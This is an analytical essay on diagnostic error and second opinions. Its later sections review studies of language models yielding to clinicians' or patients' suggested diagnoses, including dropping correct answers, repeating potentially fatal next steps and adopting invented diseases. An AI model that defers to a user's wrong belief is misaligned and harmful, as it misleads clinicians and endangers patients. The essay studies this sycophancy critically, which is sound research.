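If physicians are too sure, lowering their confidence across the board would not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and it would cause other problems. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* points out that a clinician with too little certainty causes delays by checking everything before she acts. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which less confident hospital physicians ordered more tests, and others that linked underconfidence to delayed treatment and unnecessary drugs. If a patient does have heart failure, a scan for clots exposes him to radiation and makes him wait when he may need a diuretic immediately.

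Physicians can also know what to do when they are unsure of the diagnosis. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a diagnosis from confidence in the diagnostic approach, and reports that physicians coped better with uncertainty about the diagnosis when they were confident in their approach. A physician might say that she doesn't know whether a man has heart failure or a clot, but that measuring his calves and ordering a scan will help her find out. Having such a plan seems more useful than being told to be less confident, because it gives her a way to act on her doubt.

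### Help that does not depend on feeling unsure

A tool that physicians consult only when they feel unsure will miss many of their errors. If the physician in the table asked for help with every diagnosis she rated at 80% or below, she would get help with 30 of her 36 errors, but she would have to ask about 70 of her 100 patients.

Real physicians may face a similar trade-off. In the experiment on diagnosis times, Staal's team also asked the 117 residents whether they wanted to consult extra resources. They wanted to in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. So they wanted help in most cases, but not in about a third of the ones they got wrong. Friedman and colleagues concluded that decision support cannot rely only on clinicians' sense of when they need it.

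A tool that checked every case would flag the breathless man's swollen calf whether the physician was 60% or 95% sure of heart failure. She might dismiss the warning because she was sure, and a tool that merely agreed with her might make her more sure. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reread mammograms with an AI tool changed their confidence about twice as often as their classification. The study had no comparison group that reread the mammograms without the tool.

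The same software could supply some of the missing feedback. It could record how sure a physician was of each diagnosis when she made it, add the discharge diagnosis later, and give her a table like the one above for her own patients. The table would still overstate her accuracy, because any wrong diagnosis that nobody had corrected by discharge would count as right.

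## How much a second opinion loses when it is not independent

A tool that checked every patient would still miss the errors it shared with the physician. If it also attributed the man's breathlessness to his heart failure, it would confirm her diagnosis when she most needed an objection. A second reader's value therefore depends both on how often it is wrong and on whether it is wrong about the same patients as the first. Two readers are independent when an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

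### Errors that two readers share

If two readers each get a proportion e of their diagnoses wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in e² of cases. If they tend to be wrong about the same patients, the proportion is higher. The correlation between their errors, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the readers are always wrong about the same patients.

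To derive the general formula, score each reader 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both readers are wrong, so the average of that product is the probability that both are wrong. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is r times the two standard deviations. Each score has an average of e and a standard deviation of √(e(1−e)), which gives:

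probability that both are wrong = e² + r × e(1−e)

Dividing by e gives e + r(1−e), the share of the first reader's errors that the second reader also makes. Here are the results if each reader misdiagnoses 20% of patients.

| Correlation (r) | Both wrong | First reader's errors that the second misses | Patients they disagree about | Chance that a shared diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 32% | 6% |
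| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The physician alone has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. Agreement from an independent reader has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds to 16 to 1. If the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is only 1.5 and the odds rise to 6 to 1. If the correlation is 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

The table treats every answer as either right or wrong, so two readers who are both wrong always appear to agree. Real diagnoses can be wrong in different ways. When a patient has a clot, one reader might diagnose heart failure and the other pneumonia, and their disagreement would at least give the physician a reason to look again.

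Copying is one source of correlation. Suppose the second reader copies the first reader's answer for a random half of the patients and judges the rest independently. The correlation is then 0.5, because in this simple case r equals the share copied. The second reader now catches 40% of the first reader's errors instead of 80%. But its accuracy is still 80%, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

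Hiding the first opinion from the second reader prevents copying, but the two can still make the same errors because some patients are hard for everyone. In a hypothetical example, half the patients are easy and nobody gets them wrong, while each reader independently gets 40% of the others wrong. Each reader is wrong 20% of the time overall, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and the second reader misses 40% of the first reader's errors.

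### Pooling separate judgements

If three readers each misdiagnose 20% of patients and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong for about 10%. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' separate readings of mammograms, by majority vote or similar rules, detected more cancers than single radiologists did.

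A group that beats its average member may still do worse than its best one. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues studied when a group beats its best member. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, they used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses that over 140 doctors had already made. They combined these by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's answer. The second rule also works for two doctors, who can't form a majority if they disagree.

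Under either rule, the group could beat its best member only if the doctors were similarly accurate. Suppose one doctor is wrong about 10% of patients and two others are wrong about 35%, all independently. A majority vote is then wrong about 17% of the time, mostly because the two weaker doctors outvote the best one. That is better than the average doctor, who is wrong about 27% of the time, but patients would do better if everyone followed the best doctor.

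*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* offers a practical version of this rule, based on similar results with X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. It recommends pooling readers' decisions when nobody knows who the better readers are, since the group usually beats the average reader. A hospital that knows one reader is much better has less reason to pool.

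Reading an image for cancer usually means choosing between two answers, but a breathless patient could have dozens of diseases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, studied this more open problem using the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students practise on written cases. For each of 1,572 cases, they sampled ten people who had answered separately. They pooled the answers by giving a diagnosis one point for each person who ranked it first, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. A person or group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three.

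Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. The second person raised accuracy more than any later one. On 166 specialist cases, pairs of doctors from outside the specialty were right 77.7% of the time, versus 66.3% for single specialists in their own field.

Groups of nine did 19.7 percentage points better than individuals even when each person could contribute only one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted. Their advantage therefore does not come only from having more candidates to fill a top three.

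The results also suggest that many of the errors were shared. If nine people each independently miss the diagnosis 37.5% of the time, all nine will miss it in about one case in 7,000. The groups of nine were wrong in about one case in seven. In some of those cases the majority probably outvoted a member who was right, but others were presumably hard for nearly everyone.

### Seeing the other reader's answer

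All those doctors judged alone, but a second physician on a ward usually hears the first diagnosis before she sees the patient. Combining her judgement with the first can then be less useful, even if hers is as accurate as it would have been alone.

Suppose the findings justify a 50% probability of a clot. One physician estimates 30% and another estimates 60%, so their average of 45% is off by only 5 points. If the second physician hears her colleague's estimate first and says 40% instead, she is still off by 10 points, but their average falls to 35%. Both estimates are now too low, so the errors no longer partly cancel.

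The same thing happens in larger groups, as a result called the diversity prediction theorem makes precise:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Here errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from the group's average. The group's error is the average individual error minus the diversity. For the two physicians, that is 250 − 225 = 25 when they judge separately, and 250 − 25 = 225 after one has heard the other.

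In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how much people converge when they have no reason to please each other. They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate guesses about facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses or nothing, depending on the question.

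When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer was more often near the edge of the range of guesses or outside it, so the range would mislead anyone who used it as a guide.

The paper's title overstates the harm to the group's accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the group's error fell slightly when students saw other guesses, especially the average. They attribute this to a quirk of their questions. Most students guessed too low, and a few very high guesses pulled the average up, so seeing the average moved students in the right direction.

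The theorem also implies that the students' individual guesses improved on average, because diversity fell while the group's error stayed about the same. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured such an improvement directly in one of its estimation games, where the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after people saw each other's answers. A physician who hears a colleague's diagnosis may therefore make a better decision, even though her agreement is now a weaker check on his diagnosis.

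In many European breast cancer screening programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres blind the second reader by hiding the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded reading in 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, where other readers settled disagreements.

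At a woman's first screening, when the first reader had recalled her, a second reader who could not see that decision also recalled her 69.8% of the time, and one who could see it did so 74.7% of the time. If seeing the decision caused the difference, second readers who saw it copied about one in six of the recalls they would otherwise have rejected. They did not seem to copy decisions against recall, since second readers recalled 2.3% of the women the first reader had not, whether or not they could see the first decision.

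Copying the first reader's decision to recall a woman matters because, if the second reader had disagreed, the mammogram would have gone to another reader. With blinding, centres recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96%, against 4.16% without it), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). The cancer detection rate was about the same.

The centres were not randomly assigned, and those that blinded may have differed in other ways. First readers at the centres that blinded also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), although a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. But the lower recall rate also appeared at six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are a less likely explanation.

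Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which any woman whom either reader wanted to recall was called back. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers with blinding and 75.5% without, but blinding also led to more recalls of healthy women. The first readers' decisions not to recall seem to have influenced the unblinded second readers. This is closer to what could happen to the breathless man, since a second reader who copied the first would drop the alternative diagnosis instead of raising a false alarm. However, the number of cancers found per woman screened did not differ between the Dutch methods, which makes the benefit of blinding less certain.

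Independent second readers find more cancers, but they also create extra work because hospitals have to investigate many disagreements in which the first reader was right. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, or one for every seven or eight extra recalls.

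### Physicians and language models

Two physicians with similar training may find the same patients hard, so a second reader that reasons differently could catch more of their errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) tested combinations of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians and asked each of five models for its five most likely diagnoses in each case. They pooled the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

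The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Four of them beat the average physician, but adding one physician's list still improved every model's results, and adding even the weakest model generally helped physicians a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

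But the errors were far from independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but did noticeably worse on the cases the models missed. Adjusted for readers with different error rates, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 for both the model with the fewest misses and the one with the most. Since the models never saw the physicians' answers, difficult cases probably explain much of the correlation.

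Two models were also more likely to agree with each other than a model and a physician were, especially when both were wrong, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than a physician is. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they ranked the same diagnosis first less often than they did overall. Wrong answers were therefore spread across many diseases while correct ones accumulated points, an advantage that the right-or-wrong formula leaves out.

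The Human Diagnosis Project's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Two of the researchers co-founded the project and have a financial interest in it. The researchers also pooled the answers by computer, whereas in a clinic the physician would have to decide what to do with the model's list.

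*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested that situation with a more recent system. Physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice 35.4% to 47.2% of the time, depending on the physician. In the remaining cases, the system may also have been wrong or the physician may have rejected good advice, so these figures don't show how independent the system was of the physicians.

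The benefit that Zöller and colleagues measured also depends on the model answering before it sees the physician's diagnosis. If the physician and the model are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the model will miss 44% of her errors. If it copied her answer for half the patients, it would miss 72%. Experiments on the models are needed to measure how much they copy from a clinician's list of diagnoses.

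### When talking is better than voting

Pooling people's conclusions works much less well when they know different things. Suppose the physician has seen the breathless man's clear chest film but not his legs, and a nurse has seen his swollen calf but not the film. Both start from a 10% probability of a clot. If we invent likelihood ratios of 4 for the film and 3 for the calf, the physician reaches 31% and the nurse 25%. Both would vote for heart failure, and the average of their estimates is 28%. If they tell each other what they saw, both likelihood ratios apply and the probability of a clot rises to 57%.

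Their separate judgements were both reasonable, and no way of counting votes would have produced the right answer. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* makes the general point that people who have gathered information separately can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

The studies that favour pooling could not detect this advantage, because everyone who answered a case used by Barnett and Zöller could see the same information, and the students in Zurich exchanged guesses without giving reasons. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites other studies in which social influence improved both individual and group estimates, and some in which it led to herding.

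Hospital staff often hold different pieces of information. In the tuberculosis case, the emergency staff and the radiologist had some of the clues, and others were in old medication lists. Separate votes on heart failure would not have combined these clues. But a discussion can also fail to combine them if a junior doctor stays silent.

A team could get some of the benefit of both methods by having each person write down a diagnosis and the findings behind it before anyone speaks. The written diagnoses would preserve any disagreement, and the discussion could focus on findings that only one person had noticed. To limit the extra work, Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another physician only when the first one disagrees with the models or feels unsure.

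A physician who uses a language model as a second reader can do something similar by giving it all her findings but not her diagnosis. If she never looked at the man's legs, though, she and the model may still make the same error, because her findings will include nothing about his calf.

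## Do language models anchor on a suggested diagnosis or defer to the person?

A physician who asks a language model about a patient may well mention what she suspects. If she types "heart failure?" above the breathless man's findings and the model ranks heart failure first, its answer doesn't show why. There are at least four possible explanations.

The model may anchor, so that any prominent disease name pulls its answer toward that disease, whoever wrote it. It may defer, because training has made it likely to agree with the person it is answering. It may use the suggestion as evidence, since a physician's suspicion is a clue to what the patient has. Or its answer may be so unstable that it could have changed if the physician had simply asked again.

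| | Suggestion has no author | Comes from a third party | Voiced with doubt | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Model shifts towards it | Shifts as much as for the user | Shifts about as much | Still shifts |
| Deference | Little shift | Little shift, unless the user seems to share the view | Smaller shift | Still shifts |
| Use as evidence | Little shift | Shift depends on the third party's reliability | Smaller shift | Hardly any shift |
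| Instability | Answer may change, but in no particular direction | Same | Same | Same, and rarely to the suggested disease |

The hardest distinction to draw is between a model deferring to the person and a model treating the person's suggestion as evidence. In either case, the model should yield more to a physician than to a patient, since physicians have higher status and are right more often, and it should yield less to someone who sounds unsure. Tests that attribute the suggestion to a third party or use an implausible suggestion separate the two explanations better.

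### How far a model should move

Yielding is a fault only if the model yields more than the suggestion justifies. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 20%, and a clinician then names that disease. In past cases, she named it in 70% of patients who had it and 20% of those who didn't. Her suggestion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70/20, or 3.5, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 3.5:4, a probability of about 47%.

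This calculation assumes that her opinion gives the model new information, perhaps because she has examined the patient. If she saw only the findings the model saw, the 20% already reflects most of what she knows. Suppose that among patients with exactly these findings, she names the disease in 50% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. The ratio is then only 1.25, and the model should raise its estimate to about 24%.

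A clinician's list also gives evidence about the diseases she leaves out. The clinician with the 70% and 20% rates omits the disease in 30% of patients who have it and 80% of those who don't, so her omission should lower the model's probability from 20% to about 9%. Her suggestion of a disease should shift the probability very little if the disease is implausible, even if the same suggestion would justify a large shift for a plausible one. With a likelihood ratio of 3.5, a disease that starts at 0.1% rises only to about 0.35%.

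A model that changes its answer after a suggestion has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Norman argued the same about students who responded to a distracting finding.

### Sixty-one cases with a clinician's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when a clinician shares her thinking before the model answers. They took 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026, and removed the discussion of the diagnosis. They tested 21 variants of eight models on these records. Most variants of the same model differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

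Each variant answered every case 20 times with no list, 20 times with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list. Every prompt contained instructions to give three to seven diagnoses in order of likelihood, along with next steps. Prompts with a clinician's list also contained instructions not to mimic the clinician and to analyse the case independently.

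| Change in how often the model listed the correct diagnosis | With the expert list | With the misleading list |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
| Least affected variant | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) |
| Most affected variant | +44.2 (Qwen3 80B Instruct) | −29.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Variants with a statistically significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

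The expert lists always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying them. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether gains came from copying or from better reasoning.

The misleading list was the expert's list with the correct diagnosis deleted and not replaced. The 5.4-point loss therefore shows how far models followed an omission, not how they respond when a physician insists on a particular wrong disease. Some of the loss could be reasonable, because a disease's absence from an expert's list is evidence against it. Some could also arise because the model's list held at most seven diagnoses, so each one it copied left less room for others. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of these published cases during training, which would have made the correct answers easier to keep. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent sign of this.

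More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

The misleading lists also included 246 recommended next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially harmful. On average, the model variants repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of their 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

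These shares overstate the clinician's influence, because a model might have recommended some of the steps anyway. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overlap with the harmful recommendations was at most about half a percentage point higher than when it was given the case alone. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, so the clinician's list clearly influenced its recommendations.

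Lopez and colleagues then put a statement of low confidence before the clinician's list and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Even when the list was misleading, all three models listed the correct diagnosis about as often as they had without a clinician's list, or slightly more often. Without the statement, misleading lists had lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 65.1%. Expert lists still helped when the statement was added.

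The researchers also tried describing the user as an inexperienced clinician, and combining the two prompts. Across the three approaches, the share of mildly harmful steps that models repeated in most of their runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. For potentially fatal steps, the share was already low and hardly changed, going from 3.7% to 2.9%.

Anchoring alone does not easily explain the recovery, because the full misleading list was still in the prompt. If the models were deferring to the clinician or using the list as evidence, doubt should weaken the list's influence. But if they had simply given the clinician's opinion less weight, the expert lists should have become less useful too. Perhaps a model can benefit from a good list without giving the clinician's opinion any weight, because the list names a disease that the model can check against the findings.

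### Content steering

Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for when a model's output includes more of a clinician's suggestions than the model would have produced alone. They measured it by counting how many of the clinician's items the model listed before and after seeing them. If the clinician names five diseases, and the model lists two of them on its own and four after seeing the clinician's list, steering accounts for two.

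The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs before the models saw the expert's list and 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. In a separate test, the researchers showed GPT-4o the lists that practising clinicians had written for six other cases. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3% of runs beforehand and 79.4% afterwards.

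Lopez and colleagues distinguish content steering from sycophancy because content steering is harder to notice. When a model replies "you're right, this is heart failure," the physician can see that it is agreeing with her. If it instead includes her diagnoses in what looks like its own list, she may mistake them for independent support.

The term describes the effect without explaining its cause. The clinician's items would appear in the model's list whether the model anchored on them, deferred to the clinician or used them as evidence. Lopez and colleagues often call the effect anchoring, but their comparison of lists cannot show that anchoring caused it.

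### When the clinician argues back

A second experiment in the same study addresses the cause more directly. A model first chose a diagnosis, and the clinician then argued for a different one. She argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it had been right.

GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when it was right and 97% of the time when it was wrong. For the reasoning variants of GPT-5, the rates were about 27% when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong. A model that uses arguments as evidence should yield often to good ones and rarely to bad ones. GPT-4o yielded to both at nearly the same rate. The GPT-5 variants yielded more often to correct arguments than to incorrect ones, but still rejected most of the correct ones.

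A suggested diagnosis that was hard to dismiss persuaded 20 of the 21 model variants more often than one that the findings contradicted or that no expert would have considered. This is more consistent with the models treating the suggestion as evidence than with simple anchoring or deference. But GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for even the least plausible alternatives 78.5% of the time.

Giving reasons had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 16.5% when she only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement. That would be deference, but the experiment doesn't establish that this explanation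 is correct.

### Is the model merely unsure?

If instability were the main cause, models would often change their answers without a suggestion, and would move to other wrong answers about as often as to the suggested one. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tried to correct for instability. They took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added "I think the correct answer is x", trying each wrong option in turn. They counted the model's switches to x, then subtracted an estimate of how many were random.

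Suppose a model switches to the suggested wrong option in 80 of 1,000 trials and to one of the two other wrong options in 20. If random switches are spread evenly across the three, about ten would have gone to the suggested option anyway. The suggestion therefore accounts for about 70 switches, or 7% of trials.

Christophe and colleagues print a formula that subtracts more than this. It divides the random switches by the number of times the model abandoned its answer, instead of by all the trials, and would reduce the score in this example to zero. Sycophancy that remains after such a severe correction is hard to dismiss as chance. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.23 to 0.22. For the smallest, one-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.17 to zero when the user claimed to be a medical expert, so instability may explain much of the apparent sycophancy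 in very small models.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, compared conversations in which a patient suggested a diagnosis with conversations in which the patient did not. They gave nine models 1,391 cases in the words of a simulated patient, who then repeated a belief about the diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. The belief could be a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or a disease that does not exist. For comparison, some simulated patients named no disease and either asked practical questions or expressed mild disagreement.

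In conversations where a model had rated its diagnosis as highly certain, seven of the nine models abandoned it at most 11.4% of the time when the patient only asked practical questions. When the patient disagreed without naming an alternative, the rate ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma to 93.5% for the smaller of two Llama models. Instability cannot explain a difference this large, and anchoring on a disease name cannot explain it either, because the patient didn't mention one. Deference is a more likely explanation, though a model may also treat disagreement as a request for another answer.

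The models adopted the patient's belief in 32.1% of conversations when it was a close alternative. When it was an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3 did so in 50.0%. No reasonable use of evidence would put a nonexistent disease first in half of all conversations. The two commercial models' responses were much more consistent with weighing plausibility, although they still adopted a close alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

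The patient's manner also mattered. A patient who had supposedly investigated a rare disease for months, after many doctors had dismissed her, persuaded the models in 43.0% of conversations. Three other types of patient, including one who reported that other AI systems agreed with her, persuaded them in only 12.6% to 21.9%. This gap looks like deference to an insistent person, since anchoring on the disease name would not produce it. However, years of failed diagnoses are also a modest reason to suspect something unusual.

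Manoranjan and colleagues studied patients' beliefs, and a physician's suggestion might have a larger effect. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and their automatic matching of disease names sometimes treats two related diseases as the same.

Two other studies are evidence against instability as the explanation. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found that ten models gave way more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. If uncertainty were the cause, we would expect the opposite, though the two sets of questions also differed in format. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, found that reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words did little to protect them from a patient's wrong belief. The six models in that study are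 now old.

### Who makes the suggestion

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide the best test of whether models treat suggestions as evidence. They took general-knowledge exam questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, keeping the claim the same while changing who made it.

The models yielded more often to an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than to the user, and more often still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. This pattern is consistent with models treating a suggestion as evidence, and is hard to explain if they only try to agree with the user. But the same unsupported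 claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which suggests some deference as well.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong belief had a similar effect in both cases. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to suit the reader. But training could still have made the models defer to the user out of habit, even when the user won't see the answer.

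Naming an answer also has less effect than endorsing it. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on questions in six African languages, separated these effects. On average, asserting that an option was correct raised the share of answers choosing it by 30.4 percentage points. Anchoring on the words alone would not produce that difference.

Models still respond to details that should not affect their answers. When Christophe and colleagues added "I am a Medical Expert" to the user's message, the adjusted score for DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 0.04 to 0.27. Most of the effect disappeared when they instead described the model as an assistant to a medical expert, in the instructions that precede the conversation. The two wordings are not quite equivalent, since the second only implies that the user is the expert. But whether a model is deferring to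 experts or making sensible use of their opinions, its response should not depend so heavily on where this information appears.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions, varying four features of the conversation together. The user claimed to be a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and made a false claim citing no source, one invented source or several. The false claim came either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. In half the trials, the model's instructions contained the verified answer.

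Invented sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the question (3.1% with several sources, compared with 2.0% with none), but less likely to accept one that came after their answer (5.7% compared with 8.7%). The models' written reasoning included closer scrutiny of the sources in the second case. Rejecting an invented source is sensible, but the models should not then have accepted the claim more often when it had no source at all.

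The models also abandoned a correct answer in 6.3% of the later challenges even though the verified answer was in their instructions, so missing knowledge can hardly be the reason. When the person claimed to be a physician, the odds of the model giving in to a later challenge were 2.62 times those for a layperson. We would expect an increase whether the models were deferring to physicians or treating their opinions as better evidence. The odds were 2.19 times those for a layperson when the person claimed to be a medical student but only 1.23 times for a nurse, an order that doesn't obviously match how reliable these people are.

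Outside medicine, too, models agree less with users who sound unsure. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), every open-weight model changed its answer least often in response to hedged wording. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that inappropriate agreement generally fell as users showed more openness to other views. *SWAY* (2026) treats a response to the user's certainty alone as yielding to social pressure, because certainty adds no new facts. This is slightly too strict for physicians, who are somewhat more often right when they feel sure, so a small response to their certainty would be reasonable.

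### Looking inside the models

If deference and use of evidence were separate processes, researchers should be able to remove one without affecting the other. In open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on standard tests. But they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights.

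This suggests that the two behaviours depend partly on the same mechanisms. They may still be different behaviours, just as speech and swallowing are different skills even though one injury can impair both.

Other work finds differences. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which Manoranjan and colleagues cite, Vennemeyer and colleagues linked different sycophantic behaviours to distinct directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Authority Bias in Language Models* removed cues about the source and cues about the user separately, and concluded that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable. These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because two processes can share some parts and differ in others.

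*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses "anchor" to mean an influential step in a model's written reasoning. It found that steps leading to sycophantic answers tended to mention the user and the answer choices, while steps leading to correct answers used more terms from the problem itself. This suggests deference but doesn't establish it, because a model weighing the user's opinion as evidence would also have to mention the user.

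### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies compares a model's response with what a clinician's suggestion is actually worth. An experiment could do so by giving a model the same patient's findings several times and asking for the probability of a disease that it initially puts at 20%. It would need four conditions:

- The disease name appears in leftover text that clearly belongs to another patient. Only an anchored model should move towards it.
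- The physician favours the disease but explains that she drew it at random from a list. An anchored or deferential model should move, whereas one that uses evidence should stay at 20%.
- An absent colleague who has examined the patient names the disease, and the physician has no opinion. The prompt states that this colleague names it in 70% of true cases and 20% of others. A model that uses evidence should move to about 47%, and a deferential one should hardly move.
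- The physician asks the same question again without any suggestion. The spread of answers measures instability.

To see how much weight the model in effect gave each suggestion, the researchers should record the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which under Bayes' rule equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The correct likelihood ratio would be 3.5 for the colleague's suggestion and 1 for the leftover text and the random draw. A model that gave the random draw a ratio of 3 would be deferring, anchoring or both, and its response to the leftover text would help show which.

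Parts of this design already exist. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures the change in log-odds after suggestions from different speakers at several stages of training. This could show whether the effect grows when developers train a model on people's preferences. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures how strongly informative numbers pull a model's estimates and subtracts the pull of irrelevant numbers, so a model pulled equally by both would score close to zero.

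The experiment should include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a model that ignored every suggestion would look best. It should also use many cases and several models. Existing results suggest that the answer will differ between models, with GPT-4o and Gemma 3 accepting almost any suggestion and more recent commercial models responding more to a suggestion's plausibility and source.

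### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If a model anchors on any disease name in its prompt, telling it to think independently will probably not be enough. Attributing the suggestion to somebody else or expressing doubt about it would also make little difference. Someone has to keep the name out of the prompt, including out of any triage notes and old problem lists.

If a model defers to the physician, she could present her diagnosis as a colleague's or say that she is unsure, and developers could stop rewarding agreement in training. These changes might also help if the model gives her opinion too much weight as evidence, but then it would be better for her to state what the opinion is based on. "I suspect heart failure from the triage note" deserves less weight than "I suspect heart failure after examining his legs and neck veins".

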